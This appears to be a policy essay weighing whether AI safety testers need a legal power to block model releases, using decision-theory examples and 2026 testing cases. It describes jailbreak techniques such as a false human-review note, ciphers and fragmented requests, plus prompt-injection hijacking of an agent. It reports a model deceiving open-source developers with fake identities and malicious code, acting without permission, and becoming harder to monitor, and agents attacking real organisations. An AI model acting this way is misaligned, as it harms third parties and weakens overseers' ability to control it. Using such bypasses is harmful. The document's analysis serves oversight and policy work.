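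This is an argument for waiting, and part of it no longer holds. The institute's September 2024 paper concluded that frontier models posed only limited cyber, biological and national-security risks, which did not yet justify a restrictive approach. Mythos made that judgement out of date for cybersecurity, as it did Amodei's earlier view. But scientists still have much to learn. AISI wrote in its November letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The letter was about making models safe rather than testing them, but a regulator judging whether a developer's safeguards were good enough would have little science to go on.

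How far this uncertainty counts against a power to block depends on who has the burden of proof. If developers had to prove that a model was safe, no honest developer of a powerful model could do it, and the licensing law would amount to a ban. If the agency had to prove danger, it could act when its testers had watched a model break into a well-defended network, without waiting for a mature science of evaluation. It would miss dangers that the tests did not reveal, but so would a tester with no powers. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes another way around the problem, a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the most advanced AI. Such a regulator could enforce general duties and change the detailed tests as researchers improved them.

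Leaving the decision with the developer does not improve the evidence, because the company has to rely on the same young science to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Its staff know the model better than any official, which may be a good reason to trust them on technical questions, but no one can work out from that knowledge how much risk the public should have to accept.

### Delay, large firms and politics

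Industry objected to Executive Order 14409 partly because of what might follow it. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works for the lobbying firm BGR, wrote that "general fears that a voluntary system will later become mandatory remain". Trump had been due to sign a version with a 90-day review on 21 May but refused hours beforehand, reportedly after objections from David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. Some in the industry had wanted a 14-day review. The law firm Alston & Bird advised companies to watch the details of the voluntary framework, because these would "shape expectations around pre-release government access".

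The objection to delay is serious because when a useful model arrives late, programmers and doctors do without it for longer, as do people who would use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. But the delay depends more on the length of the review than on the agency's powers. A voluntary 90-day review holds up a product for longer than a compulsory 14-day one. A veto does add the risk that the agency will keep asking for more tests. A default rule in the developer's favour would limit that risk, but it would have the drawback that Khan saw in OpenAI's plan.

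People with no stake in the industry share the worry about large firms. A House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to suit themselves, according to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) took Anthropic's warnings about AI seriously but did not want them to become a cover for "entrenching US labs". Both warnings are about the power of the leading companies in general, but a voluntary framework whose contents only a handful of companies know can also add to that power.

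An official who can refuse a release can also demand a favour for allowing it. A government might delay a model until the developer changed its answers about the president, and cite national security as the reason. The White House says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers", but later administrations would inherit a power to block, and a company could not count on all of them to keep that promise.

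Leaving a veto out of the law would limit what a politically directed agency could do, but it would not keep politicians from influencing the testing. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. A White House that directs the testers could influence which models they examine and which findings they publish, even though the testers cannot stop a release. The Tony Blair Institute wanted the law to give AISI "operational freedom and limited political control" for the sake of its relationship with industry. The agreements and orders under which CAISI works give it no comparable protection.

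## What a test result can change when the government cannot stop the release

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a standard method for valuing information. The same method can show how much more valuable an early warning would be if the government could block the release.

### The value of information

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, described how to calculate the value of information in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory* (reprinted in Howard 1983). The value is the best expected result someone can get with the information, minus the best they can get without it. An expected result is the average of the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is.

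*The Value of Information* (Macauley, 2005), a paper written for NASA, gives the example of a farmer with a crop worth $50,000. Harvesting it all today costs $10,000 and leaves $40,000. Spreading the work over two days is cheaper and leaves $45,000, but heavy rain tomorrow would ruin the second half and leave $22,500. If the farmer puts the chance of rain at two in nine, both plans leave $40,000 on average. With a perfect forecast, the farmer would harvest it all today only if rain was coming and would be left with about $43,900 on average, so the forecast is worth about $3,900.

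Now suppose the farmer has only enough workers to harvest half the crop in a day. The forecast is just as accurate, but it is worth nothing because the farmer will do the same thing whatever it predicts. Macauley makes this point about better storm forecasts, which would do little for many people in poor countries because they have few ways to act on them.

Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract, unsure what the work will cost or how low its rivals will bid. Learning the lowest rival bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the cost, although the range of possible bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs. This is because a company that knows the lowest rival bid can decide whether to win the contract. The value of information depends more on what someone can control with it than on how much uncertainty it removes.

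Unlike the farmer and the company, who act on what they learn, a government tester mostly passes findings to other people, whose interests may differ from the public's. The calculation therefore has to cover society as a whole and account for what each of those people would really do. If none of them would do anything differently, the test is worthless, however good it is. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly advises AI evaluators to specify which decisions depend on a test before they build it, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that a test report explain which results would trigger an action, such as redesigning the model or not shipping it.

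### Who might act on a finding

The developer can do the most with a test result, since it can repair the model or postpone the launch. Whether it does so depends on how the cost of the repair compares with the share of the harm it expects to pay for. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, explains that this share may be small because the company has limited funds or because the victims never sue. A hospital whose computers have been hacked, for example, may not find out which model the hackers used. Shavell also weighed administrative costs and who knows more about the risk, and concluded that the law should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment.

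Some developers may not even reply to a warning. The Chinese company Moonshot did not respond for six weeks after someone warned it about a jailbreak, according to *Chinese AI models discussed bioweapons after safety controls failed* (Rosanes, 2026).

Government defenders and the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids can prepare for a model that they cannot stop, if they have time.

The US government is a large customer and can refuse to buy. In July 2026 the head of FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use, told vendors to stay out of government if they were slow to patch their software, according to a headline that Nextgov ran beside Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). A department could likewise turn away a developer that ignored a test finding.

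Insurers could in principle do even more, because an insurer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to demand repairs or charge a higher premium. Many are currently avoiding the risk. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that clauses excluding AI are spreading through American liability policies. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to read a test result. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that two researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, read the policy terms insurers had filed with regulators and found that most of the market had taken no position on AI losses. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes four policies to create a proper market for AI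 insurance, though its stated aim is to speed up the adoption of AI.

Departments with unused powers can act too. Export controls are the obvious example from 2026. Earlier, the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial supply, to make developers report their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). A finding gives such a department a reason to use its power, and the developer knows this when it decides how to respond.

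Legislators usually act too late to affect the model that prompted a warning, but they can still use what they learn from the warning to change the rules for the next model.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example illustrates how much depends on these people. Suppose one new model in ten has a serious flaw, such as a safeguard that criminals can easily get round. Releasing a flawed model causes society a loss of 100 units, and repairing it causes a loss of 12, including the loss to users from waiting. Overhauling every model as a precaution would mean a loss of 12 per model, while releasing them all untested would mean an average loss of 10, so without a test the best policy is to release them.

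Suppose a test finds the flaw in 80% of flawed models, and assume for now that it never raises a false alarm. Since 10% of models are flawed, the test finds a flaw in 8% of all models. Each repair costs 12 and avoids a harm of 100, a net saving of 88. If every flaw found is repaired, the test is worth 0.08 × 88 = 7.04 per model. A perfect test would be worth 8.8, which by Howard's reasoning is the most anyone should spend on testing a model of this kind.

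A developer that expects to bear 15 of the harm will spend 12 on a repair to avoid it, even without a government order. So the test is worth 7.04 whether or not the government can block the release.

A developer that expects to bear only 8 of the harm will release the model without making the repair. The test still has some value if officials warn the defenders. If the defenders can avert 30 of the harm, after subtracting what their preparations cost, the test is worth 0.08 × 30 = 2.4. If the government could refuse the release until the developer made the repair, the test would be worth 7.04 again, so the power to refuse would be worth 7.04 − 2.4 = 4.64.

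| What happens after a finding | Value of the test without the power | Value with the power | Gain from the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer bears 15 and repairs the model | 7.04 | 7.04 | 0 |
| The developer bears 8, and officials warn defenders | 2.4 | 7.04 | 4.64 |
| The developer bears 8, and nobody warns defenders | 0 | 7.04 | 7.04 |

Supporters and opponents of a veto can therefore each be right about different findings. Access is enough for findings in the top row, and it achieves nothing by itself only in the bottom row, where the developer refuses and nobody else hears of the problem.

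Customers and insurers could lead a developer to make a repair it would otherwise skip, even without making it pay for the whole harm. The developer that bears 8 is only 4 short of the point where a repair pays for itself. If a bad test result would cost it more than 4 in lost contracts or higher premiums, it will make the repair, and society will gain the same 4.64 as it would from a veto.

Warning the defenders can instead discourage the developer from repairing the flaw. If their preparations cut the harm from 100 to 70, and the developer's share falls in proportion from 15 to 10.5, a repair that costs 12 would cost the developer more than it saves. A developer that expected these preparations would leave the flaw in place, and the test would be worth 2.4 instead of 7.04. The top row of the table assumes that the developer's share stays at 15 whatever the defenders do.

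One objection to a veto is that developers would tell testers less if the findings could block a release. The example suggests that this objection is strong for developers that would have made the repair voluntarily and weak for those that would not. Suppose developers did become guarded and the test missed more flaws as a result. With the developer that bears 8, a test backed by a veto would still be worth more than the 2.4 available without one, as long as it found more than about 27% of flaws. The developer that bears 15 would have made the repair anyway, so the veto would bring no benefit to offset the missed flaws. If the detection rate fell from 80% to 70%, the value of the test with that developer would fall from 7.04 to 6.16.

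### False alarms

Real tests sometimes indicate a problem in a sound model. An agency with a veto would then force the developer to spend 12 on an unnecessary repair, so the power to act on information can do harm. Unlike the farmer, who can ignore a forecast that is usually wrong, the developer has to follow the agency's order.

Let *f* be the share of sound models for which the test raises a false alarm. Nine models in ten are sound, so needless repairs cost 0.9 × 12 × *f*, or 10.8*f*, per model tested. With the developer that bears 8, the power is worth having only if 10.8*f* is less than 4.64, which means *f* must be below about 43%.

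That limit is generous because a repair is a small burden compared with the harm of 70 that remains after the defenders have done what they can. At a false-alarm rate of 43%, only about one alarm in six would be genuine, but forcing a repair after every alarm would still just break even.

The limit on the false-alarm rate is much stricter when the remedy is expensive. Suppose the only remedy is to retrain the model for months, at a cost of 60. A veto would then add only 0.8 to the value of the test, and each false alarm would waste 60 instead of 12. The veto would be worth having only if the false-alarm rate were below about 1.5%. If the remedy cost more than 70, society would do better to release the flawed model and warn the defenders. This is a problem for supporters of a veto, because a developer is most likely to refuse when the remedy is expensive, which is also when the agency most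 needs an accurate test.

False alarms also give developers a reason to dispute findings, which strengthens the case for a veto. The developer that bears 15 will spend 12 on a repair only if it is at least 80% sure that the flaw is real, but society gains from the repair if the chance is above about 17%. Between those two figures, a developer acting in its own financial interest will decline a repair that the public would want. In the example, this starts to happen once the false-alarm rate passes about 2%, because fewer than 80% of alarms are then genuine. A power to compel repairs would therefore be useful even against the more responsible of the two developers, unless the test was very accurate or the developer was more cautious than its finances required.

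The accuracy of such tests is disputed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) accepts several criticisms of safety tests, including that their results may be less statistically precise than their conclusions assume. But it rejects the view that the tests are nearly worthless, and argues that the useful question is which claims they establish. In the example, a clean result is real evidence because it lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to about 2%, but an official who then called the model "safe" would still be wrong about one time in fifty.

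### When nobody can undo the harm

The example treats the release as a single decision. In practice, people learn more about a model once the public is using it, and a government might prefer to wait for that evidence. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies the general case where some information arrives only after an activity has begun, when stopping it is costly.

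If officials could switch off a model after it had done the first 20 of its 100 units of harm, the net benefit of a repair before release would be only 8 units. A power to recall the model would then achieve most of what a veto would. It would also limit the damage from flaws that the test had missed, which a veto based on the test could not do. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022) compare liability, withdrawal and prior authorisation, and conclude that authorisation should be lenient wherever governments use it. Leniency is easier to defend for a model that runs on the developer's servers than for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

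Averages can also mislead when the worst outcome is a catastrophe. The calculation treats a 10% chance of losing 100 as being as bad as a certain loss of 10. Howard used expected profit for convenience, and wrote in a later paper that few decision-makers would be satisfied with the average alone. Most would also want to know how bad the outcome could be. A government willing to give up more than the average loss to avoid a disaster should accept more false alarms than the 43% in the example.

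### Findings that stay secret

People can act on a finding only if they hear about it. The testers tell the developer, and other departments hear through official channels. Customers, insurers and most legislators depend on publication, but CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House also kept its testing framework private and did not even disclose when companies would start using it, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. A bank that wanted to buy only tested models therefore could not have known what to ask for.

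An agency has good reason to keep some findings secret for a while, because a published description of a flaw can help attackers before anyone has repaired it. But customers don't need that description, so the agency could announce that it had found a serious flaw and that the developer had declined to repair it, without explaining how to exploit it. If that announcement cost the developer in the example more than 4 in lost business, the developer would make the repair, and the government would not need a veto.

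## What developers have done with government findings

How much a veto would add depends on how often developers act on findings they are free to ignore. Most of the evidence comes from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish alongside new models, and from short accounts by the companies and the two institutes. Developers have fixed many flaws, some of them very quickly. No developer in the cases below reported postponing a launch because of CAISI's or AISI's findings.

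In late 2024 AISI and its American partner ran their first joint tests, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, and published the results. More detailed accounts of how developers responded to such tests followed in 2025.

### The fixes of 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser for the user, on 17 July 2025. CAISI had early access, which helped its staff learn how the system worked. After the release, they attacked the product and found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

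CAISI at first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. Its team then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks the agent into following somebody else's instructions, and the combination worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company fixed the problem within one business day. People were already using the product by then, so this is a good example of a company heeding government testers but weaker evidence of what testing before release can prevent.

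AISI had more time, from May 2025 until OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August. It tried to get round the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI supplied prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that decide what to block. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI attacked the safeguards again each time OpenAI strengthened them.

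AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on many different forbidden requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that AISI found seven over four rounds of testing and that OpenAI patched them all. When the card came out on launch day, OpenAI had not yet sent AISI the updated system for further testing.

By September AISI had filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or retraining its filters. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, anyone developing a universal attack would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished.

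Anthropic published a similar account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day, 12 September. CAISI and AISI had attacked its "constitutional classifiers", filters that detect jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Adding a note that falsely claimed a human had already reviewed the material got it past the filters entirely. Other attacks disguised harmful requests with ciphers or broke them into innocent-looking fragments. Anthropic reports that it patched the first weakness and improved its filters against the others.

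One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks, rather than block only that one. This is the most substantial response to a government finding in either company's account. The testers found some of the flaws before release and some after, and Anthropic did not date individual fixes, so it is unclear how many it made before customers got the models.

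No law required either company to do this work, and both helped the testers a great deal. But the companies were repairing filters and products, and even supporters of a veto expect developers to make such repairs willingly.

### A fix that AISI could not check

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it gave both institutes a version close to the one it planned to sell and another that refused fewer hacking requests. CAISI's experts found GPT-5.5 only marginally better than an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, at tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

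AISI's results were more worrying. GPT-5.5 completed, in one of ten attempts, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI judged that the model might be able to attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own once inside. It also warned that the simulation lacked many defences that real networks have.

AISI then tried to bypass the safeguards meant to keep criminals from using these abilities. With six hours of expert work, it developed a universal jailbreak that got the model to give prohibited answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. It released the model even though a configuration problem in the version it gave AISI had prevented AISI from verifying that the final safeguards worked.

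OpenAI did have other evidence that its safeguards worked, since the final version had blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that a separate group of outside testers had found and verified. But that doesn't show that OpenAI had fixed the one AISI found. A power to delay would have had a modest use here, because an official could have held the launch until AISI received a working copy and repeated its attack. OpenAI did not report whether AISI asked for more time.

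### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, is the clearest case of a developer releasing a model despite an adverse finding. AISI had developed a new test after several models attacked real open-source software projects. In the test, a model receives a difficult hacking exercise that earlier attempts have failed to solve, and finds an internet connection that somebody seems to have left on. Other AI models simulate everything it reaches there, so it can't hurt anyone. AISI wanted to know whether Astra would stay within the exercise.

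Astra wrote malicious code and offered it to an outside software project, created fake identities to deceive the project's developers, and made useful contributions first to win their trust. It behaved like this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%).

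AISI interpreted this result cautiously because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, sometimes after spotting real mistakes in the simulation. The result is much less alarming if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real. But in real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits. AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI released the model. In separate tests, AISI found no sign that Astra would sabotage AI safety research unprompted.

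OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes all of these results. OpenAI justified the release mainly by comparing Astra with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks on each model, all taken from its staff's work, and its monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. It concluded that Astra was "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries". OpenAI also gave customers a monitoring system that can pause a model when it appears to be exceeding its instructions. OpenAI said this system came from its internal monitoring and did not credit AISI's finding.

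On 28 September, 25 days after the launch, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than previous OpenAI models. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim of progress, although both results could be right. OpenAI looked at ordinary office tasks, while AISI set out to tempt the model. But someone deciding whether to release Astra would have wanted both comparisons, and the public got AISI's only after it already had the model.

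A second warning was that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's own tests had found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did. AISI's tests gave similar evidence, suggesting that the length of task Astra can complete without writing down any reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI released the model and promised more detail in the coming months. It said it took the decline very seriously and would not accept further deterioration "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models were well behaved.

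AISI's finding had no visible effect on the model or the launch date. This does not prove that OpenAI was reckless, since the finding was uncertain, OpenAI published it, and OpenAI did not report that AISI had recommended a delay. A filter would not have fixed the behaviour AISI described, and retraining the model would have taken time. Supporters of a veto expect developers to go ahead with a launch in cases like Astra, though one ambiguous case is weak evidence for a general rule.

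### What the 2026 tests of Anthropic's models changed

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would keep Mythos Preview from the public. AISI published its warning about the model after that announcement, so the warning cannot explain the decision. A test result for one version of a model can also be out of date within weeks. A month later AISI tested a newer version, and Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed one of AISI's two simulated networks in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had previously finished, in three of ten.

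Anthropic offered its next model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners without those safeguards. Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards after the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, but it was not free to ignore that order as it could a finding.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine hacking test in July in which AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported 19 such actions and named the models as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

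AISI had to make the first repairs itself, and on 1 October it described changes to the security of its tests. Anthropic also announced changes to its alignment and security work that summer, but it had already reported three incidents of its own in which Claude models broke into real computer systems, so AISI's finding was at most one of several reasons for the changes. Incidents like these prompted the new test that AISI gave Astra, so a finding can improve how later models are tested even if it comes too late for the model it concerns.

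The published accounts of the main tests leave this record:

| Test | Time the testers had | Reported change to safeguards | Reported delay to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, biology safeguards (AISI) | From May to the launch in July 2025, then continuing | Seven attacks patched before launch | None |
| ChatGPT Agent, security (CAISI) | Not stated | Two flaws fixed within one business day | Already on sale |
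| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, jailbreak filters (both) | Not stated, but repeated over months | Several patches and one redesign | None |
| GPT-5.5, hacking safeguards (AISI) | Not stated; the jailbreak took six hours | Several updates, the last unverified | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, behaviour in hacking exercises (AISI) | Not stated | None credited to the finding | None |

OpenAI showed American officials its plans for releasing GPT-5.6 and the models' capabilities, and at their request it released the models first to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI attributed this change to the request and did not mention a particular test result.

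### Models the agencies missed or saw late

Voluntary testing can't produce findings about a model if testers never receive it or receive it too late. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of breaking a safety pledge from the 2024 Seoul AI summit. They said the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI was among the organisations that checked its models, but did not say what AISI had found.

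There is still little public information about Google. AISI signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, but no post on AISI's blog up to 26 October 2026 is mainly about a Google, Meta or xAI model. The posts about particular models mostly concern OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers. AISI may well have tested Google's models privately, but outsiders cannot tell whether Google acted on the results.

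Even when testers get a model, they may have only days with it. OpenAI did not state how long AISI had with Astra, but it said that Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests models for deception, had three days. For two of those days, Apollo could read the model's reasoning at full testing speed. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had little time and partly because Astra often recognised that it was being tested. A government agency with three days would face the same difficulty.

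CAISI and AISI get access to Chinese open-weight models at the same time as the public. They jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that it trailed the best American closed models at hacking. AISI also found that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

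These findings can help only defenders, because the weights are already public. Tests of American models partly make up for the late start. If the gap between closed and free models stays at four to seven months, a dangerous hacking ability that AISI finds in a closed model today will probably appear in a free one within the year.

### The September 2026 request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, with relaxed safeguards. AISI did not get to test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. AISI had tested Astra before its launch that same week, which suggested at first that this might be a single company's decision. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, thought it revealed a deeper flaw.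 He wrote that an institute that relies on companies volunteering "has no teeth", in a post quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy did not stop AISI from testing Astra before its release, perhaps because American testers had already seen it.

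The stated reason has some basis, because a model that can break into American networks is a risk to the United States whoever is testing it, and AISI's agents had attacked real organisations only two months earlier. But AISI's tests are also a protection, and the request asked the companies to delay them. Stan reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied. The company said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

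After the White House dropped the request in October, the British could again test American models before release, but they still had no right to. As of 26 October, AISI had not reported any new pre-release test of an American model on its blog.

Anthropic had worked closely with AISI for years, but it still put its own government's request ahead of that cooperation. As a result, AISI had no pre-release findings on Mythos 5.1 for anyone to act on or ignore.

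### Who writes the record

The published cases are a biased sample because they come from companies that cooperate, and those companies choose which successes to publish. When NIST described how CAISI's work had improved security at OpenAI and Anthropic, it referred readers to the companies' own blog posts. Detailed public accounts exist for only a few of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations.

Suppose testers make 100 serious findings and developers publicise only the ones they act on. Readers will see a series of successes whether developers act on 95 of the findings or 50. So the 2025 accounts are good evidence that developers sometimes act on findings, but almost no evidence of how often.

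Findings that developers don't act on are also the hardest to publish. The developer doesn't want to publicize them, and the agency has to consider that it might not be invited to test again and that attackers might learn of a flaw that hasn't been fixed.

The bias is only partial. OpenAI disclosed that AISI had been unable to verify the GPT-5.5 fix, and it published unflattering results about Astra on the day it launched the model. AISI published its own unfavourable comparison four days after Politico reported the White House's request, when its access to OpenAI's next model was in doubt. Successes can also go unreported, since a company that repairs a dangerous flaw may not want to describe it. But nobody outside the companies and the agencies can tell whether the public record omits more successes or more failures.

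### A record that would settle the question

A public register of tests would do more to settle the argument than more success stories. For each model, it would need to show when the agency received it, when the developer released it, how serious the findings were, what the agency recommended, what the developer did, and whether the agency retested the released version. The agency should record its recommendation before the developer responds, so that nobody can later describe a rejected demand as a suggestion. The register should also list models that developers refused to submit or submitted too late.

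An agency could at first publish only totals for each developer every six months, to keep unfixed flaws secret. For example, it might report that it made twelve serious findings, and that the developer fixed nine before release and two afterwards, and left one unfixed.

The most informative entries would be recommendations to delay a launch or retrain a model. If developers accepted most of those, a veto would add little to what access already achieves. If they fixed every flaw found in their filters but refused every delay, the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint that the manufacturer makes the final decision would be right about the decisions that matter most. American entries from before June 2026 would be particularly useful because they predate the government's use of export controls on one model. A developer that agreed to wait after that might have done so for fear of another order.

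## How the US government held back models in 2026 without a licensing law

Between April and July 2026, the US government intervened three times in the release of American AI models, although no law required developers to ask its permission. In two of the three cases, officials got what they wanted within about a day of insisting. A formal power to block releases might add little if officials can do this whenever a model worries them. But they acted without published standards, and the power they used would not work on every model.

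### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview in April with 12 partners, all American technology or finance companies, so that they could find and patch flaws in their own software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic added some 40 more software companies after consulting US security agencies. On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed a further expansion that would have brought the total to 120 (summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, 2026).

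The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials objected to adding the roughly 70 companies partly on security grounds. They also worried about computing capacity. David Sacks and others in the administration believed that Anthropic had less than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The NSA was already using Mythos, so more customers might have slowed the government's service. An Anthropic spokesperson replied in a statement to Axios that "compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

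None of these accounts mentions a legal basis for the objection, and the two sides kept talking. Some weeks later Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other press reports named a company, which denied any such link. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms could use Mythos by early June.

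The White House's opposition seems to have delayed the expansion by a few weeks and given officials a say in which partners were included. But Anthropic ended up with more partners than it had first proposed, so the opposition fell well short of a veto. According to the Post, Anthropic lost the security agencies' trust by adding the extra partners, and the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

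### What testers saw of Fable 5 before launch

Anthropic released Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards, to the public on 9 June. When Fable's filters detect a request about hacking or biology, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions.

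AISI had only a short time before launch to test the final version of the hacking safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had developed a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. They were still trying to get it reliably through a long attack from start to finish at launch. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, AISI described these results as interim, said they came from a "compressed testing window", and warned against using them to compare Fable's safeguards with those of other models.

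Much less is public about what American testers saw. Anthropic says the US government helped attack the safeguards in the weeks before launch. But the system card reports results of such attacks only from AISI, several private firms and one unnamed partner, with none from a named American agency. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

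Several sources told Fox Business that officials had described Fable to Anthropic as the first test case for Executive Order 14409 (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Trump had signed the order seven days before the launch, and the agencies had not yet written the framework it called for. Nobody had settled what a developer or the testers should do if the testers were unhappy.

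### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak in Fable within days of the launch and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reports.

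On Friday the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, but Anthropic didn't. The two sides' accounts of that day differ on most other points. An official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade the company. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to act, with no detail beyond a "national security threat". According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that the government had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or take the model down, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything.

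At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States, and it covered Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

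### How serious the jailbreak was

Sacks argued that a bypass is serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon. Fox Business reported, in line with the administration's account, that Amazon and the other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

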